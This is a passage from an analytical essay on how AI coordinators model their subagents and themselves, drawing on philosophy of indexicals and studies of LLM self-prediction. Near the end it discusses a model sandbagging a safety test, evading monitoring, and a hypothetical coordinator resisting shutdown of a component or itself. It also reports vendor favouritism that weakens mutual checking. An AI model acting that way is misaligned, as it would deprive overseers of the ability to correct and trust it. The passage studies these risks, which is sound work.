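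Each task also had to be assigned a grade of model. Proof writing went to expensive models, because a wrong attempt is hard to detect and can damage later work. Searching and tidying went to cheaper ones, since those agents could try again. This allocation developed as Lu and colleagues saw which tasks needed the expensive models, so experience updated the capability information, but partly through people. They are inconsistent about who chose the model for each task, naming the orchestrator in one place and the human supervisor in another.

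The agents also shared a lasting memory of failed approaches, counterexamples and useful techniques. It mostly recorded the mathematics rather than which agent was good at what.

The recorded costs for the whole library, of which this proof is about a quarter, were highest for coordination:

| Role | Calls | Total cost | Cost per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 219 | $8,702 | $40 |
| Proof writer | 967 | $7,545 | $8 |
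| Simplifier | 218 | $1,136 | $5 |
| Library scout | 269 | $1,043 | $4 |
| Blueprint synchronizer | 95 | $938 | $10 |

Orchestrator calls were expensive because they included so much text about the state of the project. Choosing among a handful of helpers can't explain the expense, since TRINITY chose among seven models with a tiny network. Most of the money went to keeping track of a long project, which supports Ngo's view that an overseer of large projects needs a lot of knowledge, though not specifically knowledge of its components.

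This project also had an almost ideal checker in Lean, which rejects any invalid proof but can't check whether the theorem is the intended one. Early on, the agents added an assumption that holds for only a small class of cases. Lean accepted the result and other lemmas came to depend on it, so removing the assumption meant reorganizing many earlier arguments. People caught this kind of error in six rounds of review that each found 10 to 30 problems.

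People also decided what the system lacked. When a bottleneck kept recurring, the human supervisor created a new role to deal with it, and all the roles were in place within six weeks. But the agents themselves often reported the bottlenecks. Drexler assigned the job of finding and filling such gaps to development services, whereas in this system the supervisor and the agents shared it.

When the orchestrator's conversation grew so long that the software had to condense it, the software gave the orchestrator a summary of its running subagents and its task list so that it would continue the work rather than start again. The instructions also explain how the orchestrator can look up a summary of its own run, including the subagents it launched. This information describes the coordinator's state and is labelled as its own. It may be no more than a record, but it is closer to an indexical self-model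 than any list of which components are good at proofs. The orchestrator needed it because it was acting over a long period, as Byrnes expected, and not because it was choosing components.

### General models in narrow roles

Nearly all the components in these systems are general language models. Giving a model a narrow role specializes its performance but doesn't remove its knowledge, including whatever it learned about itself in training. The setup around a model can change its performance a great deal. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same model completed 52.8 percent of a set of tasks in one surrounding program and 66.5 percent in another.

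This differs greatly from the picture many readers took from Drexler's 2019 report, in which developers train a separate, economical system for each task. Training separate systems can cost far more than adapting one general model. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to train a system from scratch for each of ten tasks, or $10 trillion in all. If a developer can instead spend $999 billion on one general model and $1 billion adapting it to each task, the total is $1.009 trillion. The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but each later one costs only $1 billion with the general model. Models trained once on broad data and then adapted this way are called foundation models, and they became the norm soon after Drexler's report.

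Most components now descend from a few base models, which is a problem for modular safety plans. A flaw in a base model can reach all of its descendants at once, and a checker built on the same base may miss mistakes it shares with the component it checks. More encouragingly, general models cost more to run than small ones, so developers still have a reason to shrink a model once its job is settled. A translation service can probably lose most of its other abilities, while a system that does a chief executive's work probably can't. Shrinking might bring back narrow components, although a smaller model may still have information about itself.

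In a 2023 review of his own report, Drexler accepted that language models differed from the specialized systems he had imagined, but argued that generality makes specialization easier, because developers can fit a general model to a role with training or instructions. That is a good defence of services as a way to organize work. He also conceded that language models had seriously weakened, but not defeated, his argument that a single general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services, and he thought general agents might be easier to develop than he had believed.

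In the same review, Drexler treated lasting memory and communication between models as strictly optional. They are still optional, but Claude Code offers its subagents memory between conversations, and the physics project relied on shared notes to avoid repeating its failures. A designer who leaves out these features so that components have no record of their own history gives up something other developers have found useful.

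### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Claude Code and the physics project each have an identifiable coordinator that somebody built. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider general capability that might arise without anyone planning it. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can perform any task people routinely perform. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that AGI may first appear as a network of less general agents with complementary skills.

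Their example is a financial report. One agent divides the job and writes the final summary. Another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs the analysis. Together, the agents can produce a report that none of them could produce alone.

In this account, coordinators split tasks, send the parts to suitable agents and combine the results. Tomašev and colleagues think a better coordinator could suddenly make an existing network much more capable. Protocols such as A2A let agents find each other's skills and exchange work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the spread of these standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents. Markets supply prices and incentives, and let an agent buy a skill it doesn't have.

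How fast the network grows depends on transaction costs, the expense and trouble of getting agents to work together. Suppose a specialist charges 2 cents for a task that a general model does for 10. Using the specialist saves money only if finding it, instructing it and checking its work costs less than 8 cents. While such costs are high, the network stays sparse. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if standards reduce them to nearly nothing, the network could grow faster than its safety measures.

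Tomašev and colleagues also allow that patchwork AGI might need no central coordinator, as long as agents can discover one another. Information about which agents can do what would then be scattered across cards, registries and prices. They expect that people might not recognize such a system at first. If no agent in it did either, the network would have general capability before any participant had an estimate of what the whole could do. That would be a counterexample to the strict relocation claim, unless the scattered records count as the system's model of itself. Tomašev and colleagues leave some room for that reading by citing philosophical work on group agents, such as corporations, that may have representations distinct from those of their members.

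Systems in use so far offer only modest support for the hypothesis. A2A is in production, but Lane found few public cards. The economic argument is that the strongest models are too expensive for most tasks, so cheaper specialists will fill the gap. The physics project used cheaper models for routine work, but its usage became concentrated on the most capable models, and two companies received 99 percent of the metered spending. Single models have also improved quickly. Tomašev and colleagues based their case partly on the observation that most models could not reliably handle software tasks that take a person three hours. Later measurements by the evaluator METR put the leading models well beyond three hours. A network of such models would also be more capable, but it would look less like a patchwork of narrow skills.

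### Common designs and necessary ones

Written descriptions may be common because they are convenient for the people who publish and use them, even if coordinators would do just as well with a list of names. Language models can read them, so developers don't have to train a coordinator, and people can inspect and correct them. Lane found that at least half of the ten valid cards lead to or describe servers for another protocol, MCP, which connects models to tools. He concludes that companies want a standard way to advertise what their software does, regardless of which protocol is used to do the work.

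To measure how information about subagents affects a coordinator, researchers have to withhold that information, as DecisionBench did. Claude Code's test for plugins comes close, but it removes a plugin's subagents along with their descriptions. Keeping the subagents and swapping their descriptions would isolate the effect of the descriptions. A company with millions of users could run that comparison on far more tasks than DecisionBench had.

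Observation is better at refuting claims of necessity, because one counterexample is enough. Claude Code and A2A refute the idea that a coordinator must know how its components work inside. No system here could refute the relocation claim in the same way, because none combines components that lack self-knowledge with a coordinator known to lack a self-model. These systems couldn't easily confirm the claim either, because the coordinators, apart from ChatGPT's router, are general language models that learned whatever they know about themselves before they were given components to manage. If Claude Code's main agent has a self-model, it probably had one before it had any subagents.

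## When a model of the components becomes a self-model

A large website runs on many servers, and a program called a load balancer chooses which server handles each request. Every few seconds it sends each server a short test message. If a server misses several in a row, the load balancer marks it as down and sends its traffic elsewhere until it responds again. The load balancer's table of healthy servers is a capability model, since it predicts which components will succeed and determines where the work goes. Engineers and philosophers tend to disagree about whether it is also a self-model.

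Many engineers would count a system's model of its own components as a self-model. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), by Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess of IBM, proposed computer systems that configure, repair, optimize and protect themselves. Their basic unit pairs a managed element, such as a server, with a manager that monitors it, analyzes the readings, plans a change and carries it out. *Self-Aware Computing Systems* (2017), a book Kephart co-edited, defines such systems as ones that keep learning models of themselves and their surroundings and use them to reason and act. Under that definition, a website that routes traffic around a failed server has a small self-model.

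The definition treats the manager and the parts it manages as one system. Suppose the company sells its servers and rents identical ones. The load balancer runs the same code, keeps the same table and makes the same choices, but the table now describes a supplier's machines. If the table is no longer a self-model, that is only because a contract changed. Defining the system by control instead of ownership would still include rented servers that the load balancer can restart, but it would also make every tool a system controls part of that system, so a carpenter's knowledge of drills would count as self-knowledge.

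This is a problem for the relocation claim, which assumes that predictions about the components describe the system's own abilities. Anyone can make that assumption true by defining the system broadly enough to include the components, but they learn nothing new from this about how the system will behave.

### Describing a system and recognizing it as oneself

Philosophers usually require more of a self-model than a description that happens to fit the system that has it. John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979) opens with Perry following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail got thicker with each lap, and eventually he realized that the sack was in his own cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he only stopped to fix the sack when he came to believe "I am making a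 mess". Perry argued that no description can replace "I" in explaining why he stopped, because he could always believe that someone fitted the description without realizing that he did.

David Lewis made a similar point in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979) with two gods who know every fact about their world that can be stated in the third person. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis concluded that the gods lack *de se* knowledge (Latin for "of oneself"), which consists in ascribing a property to oneself. Byrnes's oracle is in the same position when it models the famous machine in Mexico.

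SwarmBench, whose coordinators must delegate all the work, happens to contain a case like Perry's. Gao and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 as a coordinator and also included it among the six models that coordinators could assign work to. When Claude Haiku 4.5 coordinated, one of the six descriptions it received was of the same model. It could use that description to send Claude Haiku 4.5 suitable jobs without representing that the description also fitted the coordinator.

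Some philosophers doubt that action ever depends on the extra step. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) that an agent needs only beliefs about the world and actions it can perform. Simple coordinators support their view. A load balancer doesn't have to represent who is forwarding a request, because the only forwarding it can do is its own.

### Four tests

Four questions help to determine how much of a self-model a coordinator needs:

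1. Does it rate itself as one of the candidates for the work?
2. Does it estimate the limits of the whole set, including its own?
3. Does it revise those estimates after its own failures?
4. Does it represent that the system described is the one acting?

A coordinator that rates itself and uses the rating has a self-model in the broad sense. Its estimate for the whole set of components adds to that self-model only where it covers the coordinator's own mistakes. If the coordinator revises its self-rating after it fails, this shows that the rating tracks its performance and isn't just a number an engineer entered. A coordinator that also represents the system it describes as the one acting has an indexical self-model, the kind that Perry and Lewis had in mind.

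The table below applies these tests to the load balancer and to the three experimental systems that varied the information coordinators received about their components. It covers only what each job requires, though a language model doing the job may hold much more.

| Coordinator | Rates itself | Estimates the limits of the whole set | Revises after its own failures | Represents itself as the one acting |
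|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load balancer | No | Crudely | No | No |
| SwarmBench | No | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| CADMAS-CTX | Yes | No | Yes | Only as a label in the program |
| DecisionBench | Yes | Not required | Not required | Perhaps |

The load balancer's estimate of the whole set is crude because it covers only the case in which every server is down. In that case, the load balancer can return an error page immediately.

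CADMAS-CTX has the clearest self-rating, because its coordinator delegates only if a peer's score beats its own by a margin. Qiao also has a verifier judge each result, and the program then updates the record of whichever agent did the work, including the coordinator. In the earlier handwriting example, the coordinator had succeeded at 30 of 40 tasks and kept the work because peer Q's score didn't beat its own by the margin. If the coordinator now fails twice in a row, its score drops from 0.70 to 0.67 and the next page goes to Q.

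This self-model is tiny, with only two numbers for each kind of task. The program treats the coordinator's record differently from the other agents' records, but that distinction is a variable in a formula, and it is hard to see how it could lead to scheming. The formula also can't identify tasks that are beyond the whole team, so if every agent has a poor record, the coordinator does the work itself.

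DecisionBench requires a harder kind of self-assessment. Gao and colleagues told the informed coordinators to delegate when a peer had a materially higher pass rate "than you", but the instructions listed the strengths and weaknesses of only the other ten models, so the coordinator had to supply its own side of the comparison. Gao and colleagues had written profiles for all 11 models, including the coordinators. But the published instructions call the coordinator "an orchestrator agent" and never identify the model, so it could look for its own profile only if it already had information about which model it was. This is similar to the problem of Lewis's gods, who know every true proposition about their world but don't know which god they are.

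### Letting the coordinator do the work

SwarmBench does not require coordinators to rate themselves because they are not allowed to do the components' work. Suppose component A succeeds on 90 percent of a certain kind of task. The coordinator would succeed on either 95 or 60 percent, with equal probability, depending on which model an engineer has put in the role. If the coordinator is allowed to do the task itself, it should do so in the first case and call A in the second. Knowing which case applies raises the expected success rate from 90 to 92.5 percent. If the coordinator is not allowed to do the task, calling A is best in both cases, so knowing its own ability does not raise the expected success rate.

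Whether the coordinator's model includes the coordinator itself therefore depends on whether the design lets it do the work directly, not on how many components it has.

The same reasoning applies to the coordinator's own job of dividing tasks and combining results. It may do this badly, but it only needs to predict how badly if it has an alternative, such as asking a person to review the plan or handing the planning to a stronger model. A designer can remove that choice in advance, for example with a script that sends every plan for review.

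It can be hard to stop a language model coordinator from doing the work itself. Ruan and colleagues gave AOrchestra's coordinator two actions, delegating a subtask and submitting the final answer. As defined, the second action doesn't require any earlier delegation, so a coordinator that could answer from memory could do so without delegating. The SwarmBench group hid part of the task material from its coordinators to limit the influence of their prior knowledge. TRINITY's small router doesn't need this precaution because it can only choose a component and a role.

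Forbidding the coordinator from doing direct work can also waste ability when it is one of the strongest models available. A developer who pays for such a model will usually want it to answer some questions itself, so self-assessment is likely to return for commercial reasons even though coordination doesn't require it.

### How well language models predict their own success

Language models are not very good at this kind of self-assessment. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict, before trying, whether they would solve each of 1,140 programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from the ones they wouldn't. More capable models generally weren't better at this, although successive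 Claude models did improve.

Models can still overestimate their success when they look back at finished work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that Gemini estimated a 77 percent success rate after finishing its tasks, when the true rate was 22 percent. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, each model read the log of its own run and forecast its score on hidden tests. Every model's average forecast was too high, by 13 to 40 points.

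The most difficult test used open problems in mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of settling. An audit found that 87 were clearly stated and still open. The model's estimates averaged 61.7 percent, which implies that it would settle about 54, but it settled 9. Assigning 50 percent to every problem would have been more accurate.

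Part of that gap probably arises because the model listed only problems it rated at 50 percent or more, which would favor problems whose difficulty it had underestimated. The error is still so large that the estimates are useless as probabilities.

The estimates did help rank the problems. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher estimate about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75 percent or more, and 5 of the other 70. But the 71 percent figure has a standard error of about 10 points because the model solved only nine problems, and several of those were closely related.

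Whether a good ranking is enough depends on what the coordinator has to decide. If it can attempt only ten problems out of a hundred, it only needs to rank them. If it has to compare its own chances with a peer's measured pass rate, as in DecisionBench, its estimates also need to be close to its true pass rate. A coordinator that estimates its pass rate at 62 percent when the true rate is 10 percent will keep work that it should hand to a peer with a rate of 40 percent. Overconfidence may be one reason DecisionBench's coordinators delegated so little, but Gao and colleagues didn't report the coordinators' estimates of themselves.

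Asking a model how much effort a task needs, or how able it is to do the task, might help more than asking how confident it is. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, tested 12 models on 38 tasks and found that these ratings usually predicted failure at least as well as stated confidence. Effort ratings worked best for tasks that required a lot of reasoning.

### Learning from their own failures

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models revise their estimates. They offered each model nine programming contracts, one at a time, each of which it had a 50 percent chance of being able to complete. If the model accepted a contract, it gained $1 for succeeding and lost $1 for failing. It could see all the earlier contracts and results.

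Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. But Sonnet barely improved at identifying which contracts it could complete. It mainly became more cautious, and its stated chances of success stayed too high. In a separate test on long software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Language models therefore have mixed results on the revision test, while Qiao's two-number record passes it automatically.

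Models learn to judge their own abilities better through training than through experience within a conversation. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small models to decide, before attempting an answer, whether to solve a question or delegate it to a stronger system. They first had each model try every question five times. For mathematics, they counted a question as within the model's ability if at least one attempt was right. They then used reinforcement learning to reward choices that matched these results.

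They scored the choices with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights both decisions equally, so a model can't do well by always choosing the more common one. On mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 0.51 to 0.80 and kept its problem-solving ability. When they instead trained it to imitate the correct labels, it kept only 13 percent of that ability. Learning a self-assessment can therefore make it wrong by changing the model it describes.

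Matching the overall rate isn't enough either. One version of the Qwen model, trained to imitate explanations written by a stronger model, chose to solve 82.4 percent of questions and could solve 81.8 percent. But only 79.0 percent of its choices were right, so it would have done better by always choosing to solve. The version trained with reinforcement learning was right 87.8 percent of the time.

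### Whether the prediction is specific to the model

A model can predict whether it will succeed without any special access to itself. If a question is hard for language models in general, a model that has learned this from its training data will correctly predict its own failure, and the same prediction will be equally accurate for most other models.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well 12 models and model settings predicted their own behavior on nine evaluations, including how often a model abandons a right answer under pressure. They measured the correlation between predictions and behavior, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. When models saw the exact test items, their predictions about themselves correlated with their behavior at 0.24. When they were asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", their answers correlated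 with their own behavior at 0.28. Other models' predictions about *themselves* correlated with that same behavior at 0.35. Frontier models showed no clear advantage in predicting themselves.

Only one of the nine evaluations measured ability, but it matters most for coordinators. In it, models predicted how well they would do on different academic subjects. Models find mostly the same subjects hard, and Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4 percent of the variation they could reliably measure was specific to one model. The other models' average scores predicted a model's results at 0.83, compared with 0.43 for its own predictions. So a coordinator could get most of the information about its relative strengths across subjects from a table of other models' results, though it would still need some evidence of its overall ability.

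Studies of internal activity reach a similar result, with one exception. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would answer a question correctly. Across all questions, another model's internal activity worked about as well. They then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the model's own activity had an advantage of about 5 percent, perhaps because models remember different facts, but in mathematics it still had none. The models were mostly small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

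*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) likewise reports that, after training, Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B would be right. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer was more useful for predicting its behavior than an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, even when the unrelated model was stronger. Models therefore seem to have a little information about themselves that others lack, but their estimates of their own success depend mostly on information that anyone could have.

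In the self-rating test, a coordinator that predicts its own success from the general difficulty of the task does use a representation of its abilities, so it has a self-model in the broad sense. But an engineer could replace most of that self-model with an outside record. When Blandfort and Pawar gave a model's past results to both the model and a separate analyst model, the analyst predicted the model's behavior better than the model did (0.28 against 0.19).

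### A preference for models from the same company

DecisionBench provides a possible sign of a different kind of self-representation. Gao and colleagues compared how often each coordinator chose a peer from its own vendor with the rate expected from random choice. GPT-5.5 did so at 3.65 times the chance rate. The only other OpenAI model in the pool was GPT-5.4, which would receive one delegation in ten by chance. So about 19 of GPT-5.5's 52 delegations went to GPT-5.4, instead of the expected 5.

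Gao and colleagues list lower ratios for other coordinators. Two DeepSeek models chose same-vendor peers at 1.53 and 1.85 times the chance rate, and Gemini 3 Flash did so at 1.48 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose them less often than chance, at 0.70 times the rate.

GPT-5.5's figure is too high to be chance if the 52 choices were independent, but a coordinator could delegate up to ten times in one task, so many of the choices may not have been independent. Random choice is also a poor baseline because coordinators from other companies favored Google's and Anthropic's models. Gemini 3 Flash may have favored Google's models for the same reasons those coordinators did. A better comparison for GPT-5.5 would be how often coordinators from other companies chose GPT-5.4 for similar tasks.

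Even a real preference wouldn't require GPT-5.5 to represent that it is an OpenAI model. Its training data may have covered GPT models more than others, or it may have learned to associate the name with good results. To test for self-recognition, an experimenter could tell GPT-5.5 that another company made it and see whether it then favored that company's models. Whatever its cause, such a preference could matter for safety, because plans that rely on models checking one another work less well if models favor related models.

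### Whether the broad sense is the one that matters

The broad sense arguably matters most for behavior. Barkan and colleagues found that models' decisions to accept contracts were approximately rational, given their stated chances of success. An estimate of the coordinator's own chance of success therefore affects what it does, even if nothing marks the estimate as being about "me". Some dangerous behavior depends on the same kind of estimate. A model trying to hide its ability by scoring exactly 40 percent on a safety test would have to predict which questions it could answer. A model trying to evade monitoring would have to judge whether an attempt would succeed before risking detection. Barkan and colleagues think that overconfidence currently limits these dangers, but that calibration could improve rapidly.

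The counterargument is that a table of parts lacks what makes self-models worrying. A load balancer with a record that server 3 will go offline at midnight routes traffic elsewhere but does nothing to prevent the shutdown. Adding an entry about the load balancer itself would not change this, because the program has no goal beyond handling the next request and no action that affects the maintenance schedule.

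This is convincing about tables, but the load balancer lacks a long-term goal and the means to pursue it, and if it had them, it might not need an indexical self-model to resist shutdown. Suppose a coordinator is running a three-year drug trial, and its plan depends on a component called Model 7. If it can influence the maintenance schedule, it has a reason to keep Model 7 running, as it would with any tool the plan requires. It has the same reason if Model 7 is the coordinator itself, even if it doesn't represent that fact. An agent could therefore resist its own shutdown without recognizing that it is the system being shut down, like Perry's shopper before he looked in his cart.

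Such an agent does need a way to recognize the effects of its own actions. Bennett (2026), in *No Selves, No Consciousness*, calls a system that tags its interventions separately from its observations a "first-order self", and argues that this tagging makes causal learning possible. A coordinator could use it, for example, to correct the earlier log in which module B seemed to fail on every X task only because of the order in which the coordinator called the modules.

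The same tags provide what Byrnes wanted to leave out of his oracle. A coordinator that learns from its actions and plans over years could therefore acquire the dangerous part of a self-model even if it has very few components. But a router that makes one choice per request can store success rates for a thousand components without acquiring it.
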